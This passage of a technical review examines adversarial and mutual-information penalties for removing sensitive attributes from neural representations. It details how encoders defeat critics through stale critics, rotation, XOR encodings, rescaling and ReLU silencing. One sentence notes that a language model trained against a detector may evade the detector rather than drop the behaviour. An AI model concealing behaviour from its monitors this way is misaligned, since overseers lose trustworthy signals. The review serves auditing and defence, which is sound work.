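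The smallest error bar in those seven problems is 0.03 nats, which is too large to distinguish a representation that reveals nothing from one that lets an attacker reach 62% accuracy. Gritsai and colleagues include true values below 0.05, but MIST's predicted quantiles are most often in the wrong order in that range. Even on plain Gaussian data, with 300 to 500 samples, MIST's typical error is about 0.035 nats. The binary symmetric channel could supply test cases that use real images and have known mutual information of any size, including 0.005 nats.

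The benchmarks also give the critic a fixed target. The closest to an exception is a test in which Abdelaleem and colleagues raise the true value in five steps, with 4,000 training iterations and a fresh batch of data at every iteration. In the standard CLUB algorithm, the critic gets only one update before the encoder changes again. The steps in the test also follow a schedule that is independent of the critic. A penalised encoder instead changes in whatever direction lowers the critic's current estimate, so it can move towards the distributions on which that critic is least accurate.

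## Training against an adversary: the loop and its settings

The encoder changes in whatever way lowers the critic's estimate, so training has to keep improving the critic too. When the critic is an adversary, how well this works depends on the training loop and its settings.

### The adversary's loss as a lower bound

H(T) minus the adversary's cross-entropy loss is a lower bound on I(Z;T), which makes the adversary a relative of MINE. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, show how far the bound falls short when the adversary gives each value of T a probability q(t|z):

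H(T) − adversary's loss = I(Z;T) − average of KL(p(t|z) ‖ q(t|z))

The last term is the adversary's error. Training the adversary reduces this error, but the encoder can lower the penalty by increasing it. If q is exactly right, the error is at its minimum of zero, so a very small change to the encoder barely affects it and the penalty has the same gradient as the true mutual information. After a large encoder step, or several small ones, the adversary is out of date, and more of the drop in the penalty can come from an increase in its error.

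A related kind of adversary classifies pairs of z and t as real or shuffled. When fully trained, it recovers the same p(t|z), and it also works when T is continuous.

### Gradient reversal

The simplest way to train both networks is a gradient reversal layer, which Ganin and colleagues introduced for models that must work on data from a new source. *Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a layer that passes Z to the adversary unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. A single backward pass therefore updates the adversary to lower its loss and the encoder to raise it.

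*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) applies this to a language model that writes summaries. Each training step takes one ordinary batch and one batch balanced across five racial groups, then updates the model's adapters and the adversary together.

The drawback of gradient reversal is that the adversary gets only one update for each change to the encoder. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which defends language models against jailbreaks, found that gradient reversal worked less well than alternating between training the classifier and the main network. The paper suggests that small gradients are the cause. When the adversary classifies a representation easily, its loss has a small gradient, so the encoder gets a weak training signal when it has the most information to remove.

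### Raising the loss or making the output uniform

Training an encoder to raise the adversary's loss keeps pushing that loss up even after the adversary is only guessing. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, instead train the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's output, which pushes the output towards uniform. The table shows how strongly each goal pushes the adversary's log-odds away from the correct answer for a binary T. Negative numbers indicate a push back towards the correct answer.

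| Adversary's probability for the correct value | Raising the loss | Making the output uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| 1% | 0.99 | −0.05 |

The loss-raising goal gives the largest gradient when the adversary is already confidently wrong, and reversing the adversary's answers would then reveal T. The entropy goal gives no gradient once the adversary's prediction reaches 50%. Both goals give small gradients when the adversary assigns 99% probability to the correct answer, so the entropy goal doesn't fully solve the problem of small gradients.

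When T has more than two values, the loss can also be high even though the output is informative. In an example from Roy and Boddeti, two outputs give the correct value a probability of 33%. The first gives the remaining two values 17% and 50%, and the second gives them 33% each. The loss is the same for both, although only the second output is uninformative. The entropy goal also needs no labels for T in the encoder's step, so the encoder can train on data where T is unknown.

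With a perfect adversary, raising its loss is equivalent to raising the average entropy of its output. Both equal H(T|Z), so raising either one lowers I(Z;T). The two goals differ only when the adversary is imperfect, as it always is in practice.

In Roy and Boddeti's experiments, the entropy goal usually left less information for a newly trained adversary to find than loss-raising did. On a small synthetic problem, the new adversary's accuracy was 63% after entropy training and 70% after loss-raising. On photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, it identified the lighting 40% of the time after entropy training and 57% after loss-raising, while the model recognised people equally well in both cases. The 57% comes from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

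A stronger attacker can erase such gains. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) tested entropy training in a system that transmits face photographs. Measured leakage was 0.552 with entropy training and 0.564 for the unprotected system. A larger attacker, trained for ten times as many epochs, raised these figures to 0.571 and 0.572.

### The two-step loop

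Most implementations alternate between the two networks, as the CLUB algorithm does, but the number of adversary steps, k, can vary. For each batch:

1. Hold the encoder fixed, compute Z for a sample of the data, and take k gradient steps that lower the adversary's loss.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and take one step that changes the encoder and the task classifier to lower the task loss plus β times the penalty.

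The gradient in step 2 has to flow through the adversary into the encoder, even though the adversary's weights don't change. There are k adversary updates for each encoder update, so k largely determines how much compute training takes.

Published applications vary widely. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, used census and health records, while Öztürk and colleagues used stored face templates. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) hides gender from a model that outlines regions of an image. Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, tested a recommender on public video data before using the method at Spotify.

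| Source | Hidden layers of the adversary or critic | Its steps per encoder step | Its learning rate | Encoder's learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues | one, with 8 or 20 units | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 64 |
| Öztürk and colleagues | three of 1,024 units, plus a separate linear classifier | 3 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 256 |
| *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* | two, with 256 and 128 units | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | not given |
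| Felekis and colleagues, video data | one of 64 units for each input | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 4,096 |

### Critic steps

The clearest evidence on k comes from *Scalable Infomin Learning* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which compares three neural penalties with its own sliced penalty. The sliced penalty measures dependence along random one-dimensional projections and calculates the best critic directly instead of training it. Chen, Sun and colleagues gave the neural critics roughly the same time per encoder step as the sliced calculation, and tuned β for each method so that the model stayed about as useful as an unpenalised one.

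They measured the remaining dependence by maximal correlation, the highest correlation between any function of Z and any function of T. It is 0 only if Z and T are independent, and 1 if some function of Z matches some function of T. For a balanced binary T, the best attacker's accuracy is at most 1/2 plus half the maximal correlation, so a maximal correlation of 0.07 limits accuracy to at most 53.5%.

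| Task and attribute to remove | No penalty | Adversary that maximises correlation | Adversary that classifies pairs | vCLUB | Sliced penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census, share of women in an area | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Adult census records, race | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| dSprites drawings, shape | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| CMU-PIE faces, expression | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

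All three neural penalties removed much of the dependence, but they left two to six times as much as the sliced penalty did. Chen and colleagues gave the two adversaries more steps to test whether too few steps had caused the gap.

| Task | Adversary | Steps | Remaining dependence | Seconds per critic phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census | correlation | 2 → 50 | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 2.46 |
| US Census | pairs | 3 → 20 | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.10 → 2.15 |
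| dSprites | correlation | 6 → 50 | 0.48 → 0.12 | 0.79 → 1.90 |
| dSprites | pairs | 8 → 50 | 0.34 → 0.31 | 0.81 → 2.01 |
| CMU-PIE | correlation | 6 → 50 | 0.36 → 0.26 | 0.75 → 5.67 |
| CMU-PIE | pairs | 8 → 50 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.84 → 6.59 |

On the census data, both adversaries matched the sliced penalty once they had more than 20 times as long. On the images, extra steps helped much less. The correlation adversary came close on dSprites, but its reconstruction error rose from 0.61 to 0.87, compared with 0.50 for the sliced penalty. Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can fail because the critic takes too few steps or because the joint optimisation is difficult, and only the first is easy to fix.

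In tests for dependence in fixed synthetic data, the fully trained pair classifier was the most sensitive method, so neural critics aren't inherently less sensitive. But the classifier took 30 seconds to train, against 0.14 seconds for the sliced test, which is too slow to repeat for an encoder that changes thousands of times.

These comparisons come from the developers of the sliced method, who measure success by a correlation between functions, which resembles what the sliced penalty minimises. They estimate maximal correlation with two neural networks, which can miss dependence just as a critic can. Their results suggest that this happened on CMU-PIE, where a classifier predicted the expression with 68% accuracy after vCLUB training. If the two expressions are equally common, as their stated ideal of 50% implies, that accuracy requires a maximal correlation of at least 0.36, but they report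 0.16. The sliced penalty's advantage on CMU-PIE doesn't depend on that estimate, since the same kind of classifier reached only 51% on the representation trained with the sliced penalty.

### Critic size

The adversary must be at least as capable as the people the representation is meant to stop. Madras and colleagues describe a data owner who sells representations to a buyer who may try to discriminate. If the training adversary is too weak, the owner underestimates how much the buyer could discriminate. Madras and colleagues therefore give the adversary the whole representation rather than just the model's predictions, which reveal less.

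A small adversary can also make training look more successful than it is. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the correlation between the adversary's predictions and the true attribute gradually fell during training, but a classifier trained afterwards could still recover the attribute. The paper suggests that this may be because the adversary had limited capacity or because the attribute is linked to the prediction target.

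A larger adversary takes longer to train, so increasing its size without increasing k may not help. Öztürk and colleagues train a large network and a linear classifier side by side, and the encoder has to defeat both. They also keep the representations from the last 256 batches and train the adversary on a random one of these along with the current batch. This helps the adversary still detect ways of encoding T that the encoder has recently abandoned, which makes it harder for the encoder to switch back to them.

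The developer also has to train the adversary on the same representation that will be released. In one variant of their method, Öztürk and colleagues trained the adversary on a noisy sample of each template but stored the noise-free mean. The adversary predicted gender with at most 51.8% accuracy, while a new attacker reached at least 62.2% on the stored templates. For balanced groups, 62.2% accuracy implies at least 0.030 nats of mutual information between template and gender, about 50 times the minimum implied by 51.8%. Some of the gap probably comes from the noise rather than from a weak adversary.

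### Batch size and class balance

The critic's batch can differ in size from the encoder's. Chen and colleagues used 5,000 or 10,000 cases for the critic phase and encoder batches of 128 or 512 on the image tasks. They found vCLUB especially sensitive to its settings. They recommend a batch of at least 256, a learning rate of about 0.0001 and a β of 0.01 or less, and suspect that noisy estimates from small batches make training unstable.

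If one value of T is rare, cross-entropy gives it little weight. Madras and colleagues give an example in which 5% of people belong to group 1. Z equals 1 for 40% of them but for only 3% of everyone else. An adversary trained on cross-entropy still assigns group 0 the higher probability for either value of Z. It therefore always predicts group 0, and its predictions show no difference between the groups, even though the statistical distance between their distributions of Z is 0.37.

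Cross-entropy detects the leak in this example but penalizes it only weakly. The adversary's probability for group 1 rises from 3% to 40% when Z is 1, and its loss falls below H(T) by 0.032 nats, exactly the true mutual information. Madras and colleagues take the example as a reason to replace cross-entropy with an absolute error averaged within each group. Balancing the batches so that they contain equal numbers from each group also makes the cross-entropy penalty stronger, since the same difference between groups then gives 0.115 nats. Balancing doesn't change the target, because Z is independent of T in the balanced data exactly when it is independent in the original data.

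### Learning rates

A simple model shows why two networks that each follow their gradient can fail to converge. The two groups are equally common, and Z is normal with variance 1 and mean w in one group and −w in the other. The adversary's log-odds for the first group are vz. Ignoring the task loss, the penalty is roughly vw/2 − v²/8 when v and w are small. For a given w, the best v is 2w, at which the penalty equals the information, about w²/2.

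If w is positive, the adversary raises v, and the encoder lowers w in response. When w reaches zero, v is still positive, so the encoder keeps lowering w until it is negative. The adversary is now wrong more often than right, and the penalty is negative even though Z reveals T again. The adversary then lowers v, and when v passes through zero, the penalty is zero but w is still negative. A low penalty at one step may therefore be only one point in a cycle.

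When both networks update at the same time, these cycles shrink only if the encoder's learning rate times β is below 1, and they grow if it is above 1. If the adversary updates first and the encoder responds to the updated adversary, this limit disappears at moderate learning rates. How quickly the cycles die out then depends on the adversary's learning rate and not on β, which is a reason to give the adversary a higher rate than the encoder.

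The linear game that Roy and Boddeti use to illustrate cycling is less convincing. They report that raising the loss makes the weights rotate around the solution, while the entropy goal converges. But all their samples have the same input, so Z cannot carry any information. Given the losses they describe, raising the loss should make the weights follow part of a circle and then stop.

Acuna and colleagues prove more generally that, near a stable solution, their approximation to gradient descent with a reversal layer converges only below a maximum learning rate, which is lower when the rotation is stronger. On handwritten digits, the widely used optimiser Adam diverged at rates above 0.001. Their remedy is to take a trial step, recompute the gradient there and then move by the average of the two gradients. This took less than twice as long per step and raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8% on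 one task, applying a model trained on computer-generated images to photographs. They measured performance on new data but not how much the representation leaked.

Raising the adversary's learning rate helps only up to a point. In tests by Chen and colleagues, raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 to make up for limited training time often produced a worse adversary, so they recommend 0.001 for both networks. The ratios of 5 and 10 in the settings above come from lowering the encoder's learning rate instead, which also gives the adversary more time to adjust to changes in the encoder.

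### Penalty weight

No value of β carries over from one project to another, because its effect depends on the scale of both losses. Madras and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 4, Öztürk and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 3,000, and the recommended maximum for vCLUB is 0.01.

Felekis and colleagues suggest raising the penalty weight from zero and keeping the largest weight at which task performance on validation data stays within a chosen tolerance of the unpenalised model's. This protects task performance but doesn't test whether the information has been removed. If Y and T are strongly associated, the tolerance has to allow for the accuracy lost by removing the information, or the chosen weight will be too low.

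They also introduce the penalty gradually. On the video data, its weight is zero for the first 25 steps, rises steadily to 0.3 over the next 50 and then stays there. Without this warm-up, early in training the encoder responds to an adversary whose weights are still almost random, so the adversary's gradient has little to do with T.

### Early stopping

Developers often stop training at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. With an adversarial penalty, this rule can select a model that still carries most of the information the penalty was meant to remove. Suppose Z carries 0.30 nats of that information after the first epoch, but the untrained adversary detects only 0.01. By epoch 50, Z carries 0.02 nats and the adversary detects 0.018. If the task loss is the same at both checkpoints, the first has the lower total loss, even though it leaks 15 times as much.

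Chen and colleagues ran into this problem and found that adversarial methods often did better without early stopping. Training for a fixed number of epochs avoids the bias towards early checkpoints, but it can still stop at an unlucky point in a cycle.

Madras and colleagues use a more reliable rule. They save the encoder every 50 epochs, train seven new classifiers on each saved version and choose the version whose classifiers have the lowest median sum of error and unfairness. These classifiers predict the task label, so they show whether ordinary users of Z would treat the groups differently. A developer concerned with privacy would train them to predict T instead. The final audit must use different cases from those used to choose the checkpoint, because the choice favours checkpoints that happened to do well on those cases.

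### A production recommender

Spotify has used a penalty of this kind in a model that ranks songs for personalised playlists. The training data contain only songs selected by an earlier system, so a song's features partly reflect the listeners it was shown to. Felekis and colleagues penalise the information in a song's representation about the user and the session, so that the model relies less on these patterns. The model still receives the user and session data separately.

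They apply gradient reversal to InfoNCE because it fitted easily into the existing training system. InfoNCE is a lower bound, so reducing it doesn't guarantee that the true mutual information falls. They therefore also log an upper-bound estimate called NCE-CLUB, which is the critic's average score on real pairs minus its average on shuffled pairs. The unknown constant that InfoNCE leaves in each song's scores cancels in this subtraction. Both estimates rose while the critic warmed up and fell once the reversal began.

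At the end of training, the upper estimate was at most a fifth of the lower bound for the model without the penalty. If both bounds are valid, the true mutual information fell by at least a factor of five. The lower bound for the original model is valid on average for any critic. But Felekis and colleagues acknowledge that the upper estimate is only guaranteed to be an upper bound if the critic is optimal, and nobody can confirm from the log that it is.

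Suppose the original representation carries 1 nat that the critic can detect and another 2 nats that it can't. Training reduces the detectable part to 0.05 nats and leaves the rest unchanged. The lower bound for the original model is about 1 nat, and the final upper estimate is about 0.1 nats. Together they suggest at least a tenfold reduction, but the true value has fallen only from 3 nats to 2.05.

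The log is more useful as a warning. If the penalised bound falls but the upper estimate stays high, the encoder may be exploiting a weakness in the bound, such as badly scaled scores. In that case, Felekis and colleagues recommend penalising NCE-CLUB directly. If both fall, the log rules out some such failures, but it can't rule out information that the shared critic has missed.

In a two-week test with millions of users, the recommender increased song streams by 0.75% and minutes played by 0.50%, and reduced skips by 0.61%, compared with a model of the same capacity. On the public video data, Felekis and colleagues generated artificial clicks and added a feature that did not affect the clicks but was strongly linked to user type during training. When they randomised this feature, the ordinary model's AUROC fell from 0.725 to 0.691, while the penalised model's stayed at about 0.72.

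These tests show that the predictions relied less on misleading patterns, which is what a recommender needs. They don't measure how much someone with access to the song representations could learn about the users. Felekis and colleagues don't report training an attacker on the frozen representations.

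## How a model can lower the penalty without removing the information

The encoder can lower an adversary's estimate either by removing information about an attribute or by making that information harder for the adversary to detect. Gradient descent does not distinguish between the two, because it adjusts each weight according to how a small change in that weight affects the estimate. A model can therefore learn to conceal the attribute without any intent. Likewise, when a language model is trained against a detector and the detector stops flagging a behaviour, the behaviour may have stopped or the detector may no longer recognise it.

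### A critic that is out of date

Suppose Z is a single bit that agrees with a balanced T 90% of the time, so it carries ln 2 − h(0.9), or 0.368 nats. A well-trained q gives probability 0.9 to the value of T that matches Z and 0.1 to the other. Real pairs match 90% of the time and shuffled pairs match half the time, so

vCLUB = (0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) − (0.5 ln 0.9 + 0.5 ln 0.1) = 0.4 ln 9 = 0.879

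Now the encoder flips the bit while q stays the same. Real pairs match only 10% of the time, and

vCLUB = (0.1 ln 0.9 + 0.9 ln 0.1) − (0.5 ln 0.9 + 0.5 ln 0.1) = −0.4 ln 9 = −0.879

If the same network serves as an adversary and the model flips the bit in Z, the network's accuracy falls from 90% to 10% and its lower bound on the mutual information falls from 0.368 to −1.390 nats. But Z still carries 0.368 nats, because flipping a bit is a one-to-one map.

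This is a counterexample to Li and colleagues' claim that vCLUB is an upper bound for any q. It violates the condition in Theorem 3.2 of Cheng and colleagues because, after the flip, the distribution implied by q is 1.758 nats from the real pairs but only 0.511 nats from the shuffled ones.

Gradient descent can reach the flipped bit in small steps. Let a be the share of cases in which Z agrees with T. With q fixed, vCLUB is linear in a and equals (a − 0.5) ln 9.

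| Agreement a, also the old adversary's accuracy | vCLUB with the old q | vCLUB with a refitted q | True information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.879 | 0.879 | 0.368 |
| 70% | 0.439 | 0.169 | 0.082 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.439 | 0.169 | 0.082 |
| 10% | −0.879 | 0.879 | 0.368 |
| 0% | −1.099 | infinite | 0.693 |

The first steps remove information, but once agreement falls below 50%, the encoder overshoots and puts information back, as in the cycles described in the previous section. If the input determines T, the encoder can continue until a is zero. Z then reveals T completely and leaks more than it did at the start.

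With more dimensions, the penalty can fall while Z keeps all its information about T. Suppose the task needs a signal in Z that also reveals T, and the noise is equal in every direction. Shrinking the signal would raise the task loss, but rotating Z would not if the task classifier adjusts. The penalty from a fixed linear q is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the signal and the direction q uses. It is zero at 90 degrees and most negative at 180 degrees, although the true information is the same at every angle.

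Some of these failures are visible in the training log. A held-out estimate clearly below zero means that q is wrong, and an adversary that is right 10% of the time is as strong a sign of leakage as one that is right 90% of the time. But a signal that has rotated by 90 degrees gives an estimate of zero and chance accuracy, just as successful removal does. To distinguish the two, the developer can freeze the encoder and keep training q. If the estimate rises, part of the earlier fall came from q's error.

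*CLEAR* notes that the usual remedy is to give q a higher learning rate and more updates than the main model. Developers can also set the penalty to zero whenever the estimate is negative. This stops the encoder from overshooting in the one-bit example, but it doesn't prevent the rotation to 90 degrees.

### A critic that cannot express the pattern

Even a critic that is fully refitted at every step can miss information if its architecture is too simple. Suppose Z is two independent fair bits and T is their exclusive or. The average of Z is the same when T = 0 as when T = 1, so the best linear critic gives an estimate of zero. But the two bits together determine T, so the true mutual information is 0.693 nats.

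An encoder can reach this arrangement gradually. Suppose it starts with one bit that equals T. It then begins to invert that bit for photographs brighter than a threshold, and records in a second bit whether it has done so. If brightness is unrelated to T and a share r of the photographs exceeds the threshold, the first bit agrees with T for a share 1 − r of them all. The best linear critic gives the second bit no weight, and its estimate is ln 2 − h(r).

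| Share of photographs with the bit inverted | Best linear critic's estimate (nats) | True information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10% | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| 30% | 0.082 | 0.693 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 |

Each small rise in r lowers the penalty, so the penalty's gradient favors raising r from the start. Z still contains an inverted copy of T and the information needed to recover the original. A task classifier with one hidden layer can therefore undo the inversion, so task performance need not suffer.

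The log looks the same as it would if the information had been removed. The estimate falls smoothly to zero, never becomes negative and does not rise when the critic trains for longer. If T and Y are strongly associated, comparing the task loss with I(Y;T) can still reveal that the information remains. Otherwise the developer has to try a different kind of critic.

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, found signs of this problem in census records. They trained several kinds of income classifier on each method's representations and measured how differently the classifiers treated men and women. They then scored each method by the share of achievable combinations of accuracy and fairness it covered. LAFTR, the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, scored 0.235 with a logistic regression classifier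 and 0.089 with a random forest. Gupta and colleagues' own method, which does not use an adversary, scored 0.309 and 0.303 respectively. LAFTR's representations therefore appeared much fairer when tested with a simple classifier than with a flexible one.

A more flexible critic is the obvious remedy. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging a family of predictors never raises its lowest achievable loss, so a larger family detects at least as much information if training finds its best member.

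### A representation that is hard to learn from

An adversary that is flexible enough in principle may still fail to learn from Z in the form the encoder produces. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) attacked three adversarial methods on the Adult census data, where T is a person's sex. Two of these methods were MaxEnt-ARL, which is Roy and Boddeti's entropy method, and Adversarial Forgetting, which learns a mask that blocks parts of the representation.

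| Method | Adversaries of the kind used in training | Their accuracy | Stronger attack | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt-ARL | two hidden layers of 64 units | 50.00% | simple preprocessing of Z | 85.18% |
| LAFTR | one hidden layer of 8 units | 72.05% | three layers of 200 units | 84.58% |
| Adversarial Forgetting | two hidden layers of 50 units | 66.68% | simple preprocessing of Z | 74.50% |

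Balunović and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies within the two groups, so always guessing the larger group scores only 50%, even though that group makes up 67.4% of the people in the data. The MaxEnt-ARL representation therefore seemed to reveal nothing about group membership. But if the groups were equally large, an accuracy of 85.18% would require at least 0.27 nats of information about group membership.

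LAFTR's result reflects a limited critic, since a larger network was enough to break it. The preprocessing from Gupta and colleagues that broke the other two methods is standard scaling, in which the attacker subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, using statistics from the training set. A classifier with the same architecture as the training adversary could not predict sex at all from the original representations, but predicted it easily after scaling. Some representations led to larger differences in treatment between men and women than an ordinary model trained with no fairness constraint.

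Scaling is a one-to-one map, so it doesn't change how much information a representation contains, but it does change how easily that information can be learned. Suppose an encoder multiplies a coordinate by 0.01. An adversary then needs a weight 100 times larger to make the same prediction, but the gradient for that weight is 100 times smaller. Plain gradient descent therefore needs about 10,000 times as many steps. Adam, whose step size depends much less on the size of the gradient, still needs about 100 times as many.

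An adversarial penalty encourages the model to shrink the coordinate, because while the adversary's weights are fixed, shrinking it brings the adversary's predictions closer together and lowers the penalty. The task classifier can compensate with larger weights, so task performance need not fall.

Poor scaling is probably not the whole explanation, however. Gupta and colleagues also trained MaxEnt-ARL with batch normalisation in the adversary, which rescales each input in much the same way, and the result hardly changed. In their set-up this adversary got only one update for each update of the other networks, so it may also have lagged behind them.

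More elaborate attacks can undo more elaborate changes of format. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, call theirs de-censoring:

1. The attacker collects labelled inputs and trains an ordinary model to predict T from X.
2. A small network learns to convert the censored representation of each input into that model's internal features.
3. A classifier predicts T from the converted features.

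On one set of face photographs, the task was to predict gender and the attribute to hide was race. Always guessing the most common race gave 42.5% accuracy, and an attacker using the uncensored representation reached 62.2%. Adversarial training reduced the attacker's accuracy to 53.3%, but de-censoring raised it back to 59.4%, reversing about two thirds of the apparent improvement. On photographs of places, where the attribute to hide was the exact type of scene, the attacker's accuracy was 31.0% without censoring, 12.6% with it and 19.7% after de-censoring.

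De-censoring helped much less against a second method, which also limits the total information that Z carries about the input. On the faces, de-censoring raised the attacker's accuracy from 53.3% to only 54.3%. Song and Shmatikov attribute the difference to this limit. The limit also reduced gender accuracy, which was 88.2%, compared with 90.2% after adversarial training.

To catch rescaling, the developer can log the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate of Z. A standard deviation that keeps shrinking while the task loss stays the same is a warning sign, as is an adversary loss that stays exactly at H(T) from early in training. Standardising Z inside the encoder removes the simplest version of the problem, because the adversary and any later user then receive the same scaled values.

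Adding noise of a fixed size to Z is a stronger remedy. Shrinking the signal then does remove information, and if the gap between the groups becomes 100 times smaller, a small leak falls by a factor of about 10,000. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues found that methods with deterministic representations were particularly vulnerable to their attack. The noise has to be part of the released representation, because anyone who receives the noise-free version can undo the shrinking by rescaling it.

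### An output that stops responding

If the penalty applies to a model's output, training can suppress that output without removing the feature inside the model. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies this in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input has 16 features, each present 10% of the time, and the network compresses them into four numbers. After ordinary training, an extra loss term penalises the output for one feature, B. This term penalises the size of the output rather than its mutual information with B, but in both cases it matters where the gradient acts.

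Each output passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training can therefore suppress B's output by lowering its bias, a constant added to the score before the ReLU. The score still rises when B is present, but rarely above zero. In the main experiment, Samanta and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and measured how well the output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it. After suppression, the AUROC was 0.505, barely above chance. Restoring only the saved bias raised the average over 100 models to 0.815.

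The attack recovered the feature only partly. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. The attack also needs the bias from an earlier checkpoint. Because the encoder was fixed, it could not have lost the feature, so this experiment shows only that an output can be silent while the representation still contains the feature.

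The experiments with a trainable encoder are more informative about penalties. Samanta and colleagues started from the suppressed models and compared three ways of continuing. The table shows the size of B's contribution to the compressed representation and the AUROC of two attackers trained on that representation.

| Further training | Size of B's contribution | Linear attacker | Decision-tree attacker |
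|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| B's output only, including its penalty | 0.176 | 0.882 | 0.944 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B still in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B removed from the inputs | 0.200 | 0.702 | 0.927 |

Training on B's own output barely weakened B. One likely reason is that a ReLU passes back no gradient when its output is zero, so the penalty stops acting on the encoder at that point. Training on the other outputs did weaken B, because B took up space that they needed. That pressure exists only because B is independent of the other features. When T helps to predict Y, the task loss instead rewards the encoder for keeping T.

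Even the weakened feature was still in the representation. The linear attacker was close to chance, but the decision trees reached 0.718. Adding noise equal to 10% of the representation's original size reduced this to 0.506, so the encoder had shrunk B's contribution rather than deleted it, and the shrinkage again needed noise to be effective.

Silencing happens only with activations that cut off at zero. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the penalty reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the output still ranked the inputs as well as before, with the AUROC unchanged at 0.85.

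When an output has been silenced, its logged values are exactly zero for almost every input, and the penalty gradient vanishes before the encoder has changed much. The developer can check the scores before the ReLU or apply the penalty to the hidden layer instead. Neither step is necessary if outsiders only receive the output, since they cannot learn more from it than it contains. But this protection ends if someone gets access to the hidden layer or retrains the last layer.

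### Information that the penalty does not cover

A penalty on one layer does not limit the information in the layers before it. If each layer computes its values only from the previous one, the data processing inequality guarantees that earlier layers hold at least as much information about T as later ones. Song and Shmatikov tested how much this helps someone who obtains the whole model. They trained a five-layer network to predict gender from faces and used an adversary to remove identity from one layer at a time. They then built an identity classifier on each layer, fine-tuned it on a small dataset and compared it with a model trained from scratch on the same data.

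When the fourth layer was censored at the mildest strength, a classifier built on the fifth layer was only 0.5 percentage points better than the model trained from scratch, but one built on the third layer was 6.7 points better. Censoring the third layer instead kept the advantage below 1.5 points whichever layer the attacker used. This reduced gender accuracy by 0.6 points, but at the highest strength the reduction was 45 points. Censoring can therefore protect a whole model in some cases, but it requires careful tuning.

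In these experiments the information stayed in place, but in a network with several branches, gradient descent can also move it. Suppose the task classifier receives Z₁ and Z₂, and the penalty covers only Z₁. If the task benefits from information about T, the encoder can shift that information from Z₁ to Z₂, which lowers the penalty without hurting task performance. A skip connection, which carries values around the penalised layer, lets the encoder do the same. Disentanglement methods rely on this effect, but the penalty doesn't hide T from outsiders who receive both parts.

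Penalising each part separately can miss information that the parts carry together. If Z₁ is a random bit and Z₂ is the exclusive or of that bit and T, a perfect critic on each part would correctly estimate zero mutual information with T, but the two parts together determine T. A single critic therefore has to take as input everything that a recipient will get.

The penalty can also miss information because of the training data. If every training example has the same value of T, the information about T in that data is zero whatever the encoder does, so no critic can make the penalty positive. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and tested them on faces of four races. An attacker could infer race from the representations with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, close to the 62.2% for a model trained on all four races.

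This kind of failure doesn't appear in the penalty's log, because the estimate may be correct for the layer and data it covers. To detect it, the developer has to list everything that will leave the system and measure the information in each item, using data that includes every value of T.

### Whether a stronger critic is enough

There is a good argument that a larger critic, refitted often, would close most of these gaps. Information that helps the task has to be in a form the task classifier can use, and that classifier is usually a small network, so a critic of similar size should be able to use the information too. The developer can also give the critic the task classifier's output as an extra input. This adds no information, since the classifier computes its output from Z, but it means the critic doesn't have to learn from scratch what the classifier has already learned.

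This argument doesn't cover information that nothing in the model uses. Such information can remain in Z, in any form, because no part of the loss removes it. The encrypted message in Xu and colleagues' example is the extreme case. None of the experiments here suggests that gradient descent finds such encodings. The encoders defeated their adversaries with much simpler ones.

The adversary's size also wasn't the main weakness in several of these cases. Song and Shmatikov's attackers had the same architecture as the training adversary and still recovered the attribute. In Adversarial Forgetting, Gupta and colleagues updated the adversary ten times for every update of the other networks, but standard scaling still exposed what it had missed. Similarly, in the previous section, more critic steps closed the gap on census data but helped much less on images.

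Raising the penalty weight does not reliably remove the information. Song and Shmatikov found that a stronger penalty made the attacker more accurate on the face photographs and on a set of restaurant and business reviews. They suggest that the adversary's term may have dominated the optimisation. On two other datasets, a stronger penalty hurt performance on the task while the attacker's accuracy fell only slightly or not at all.

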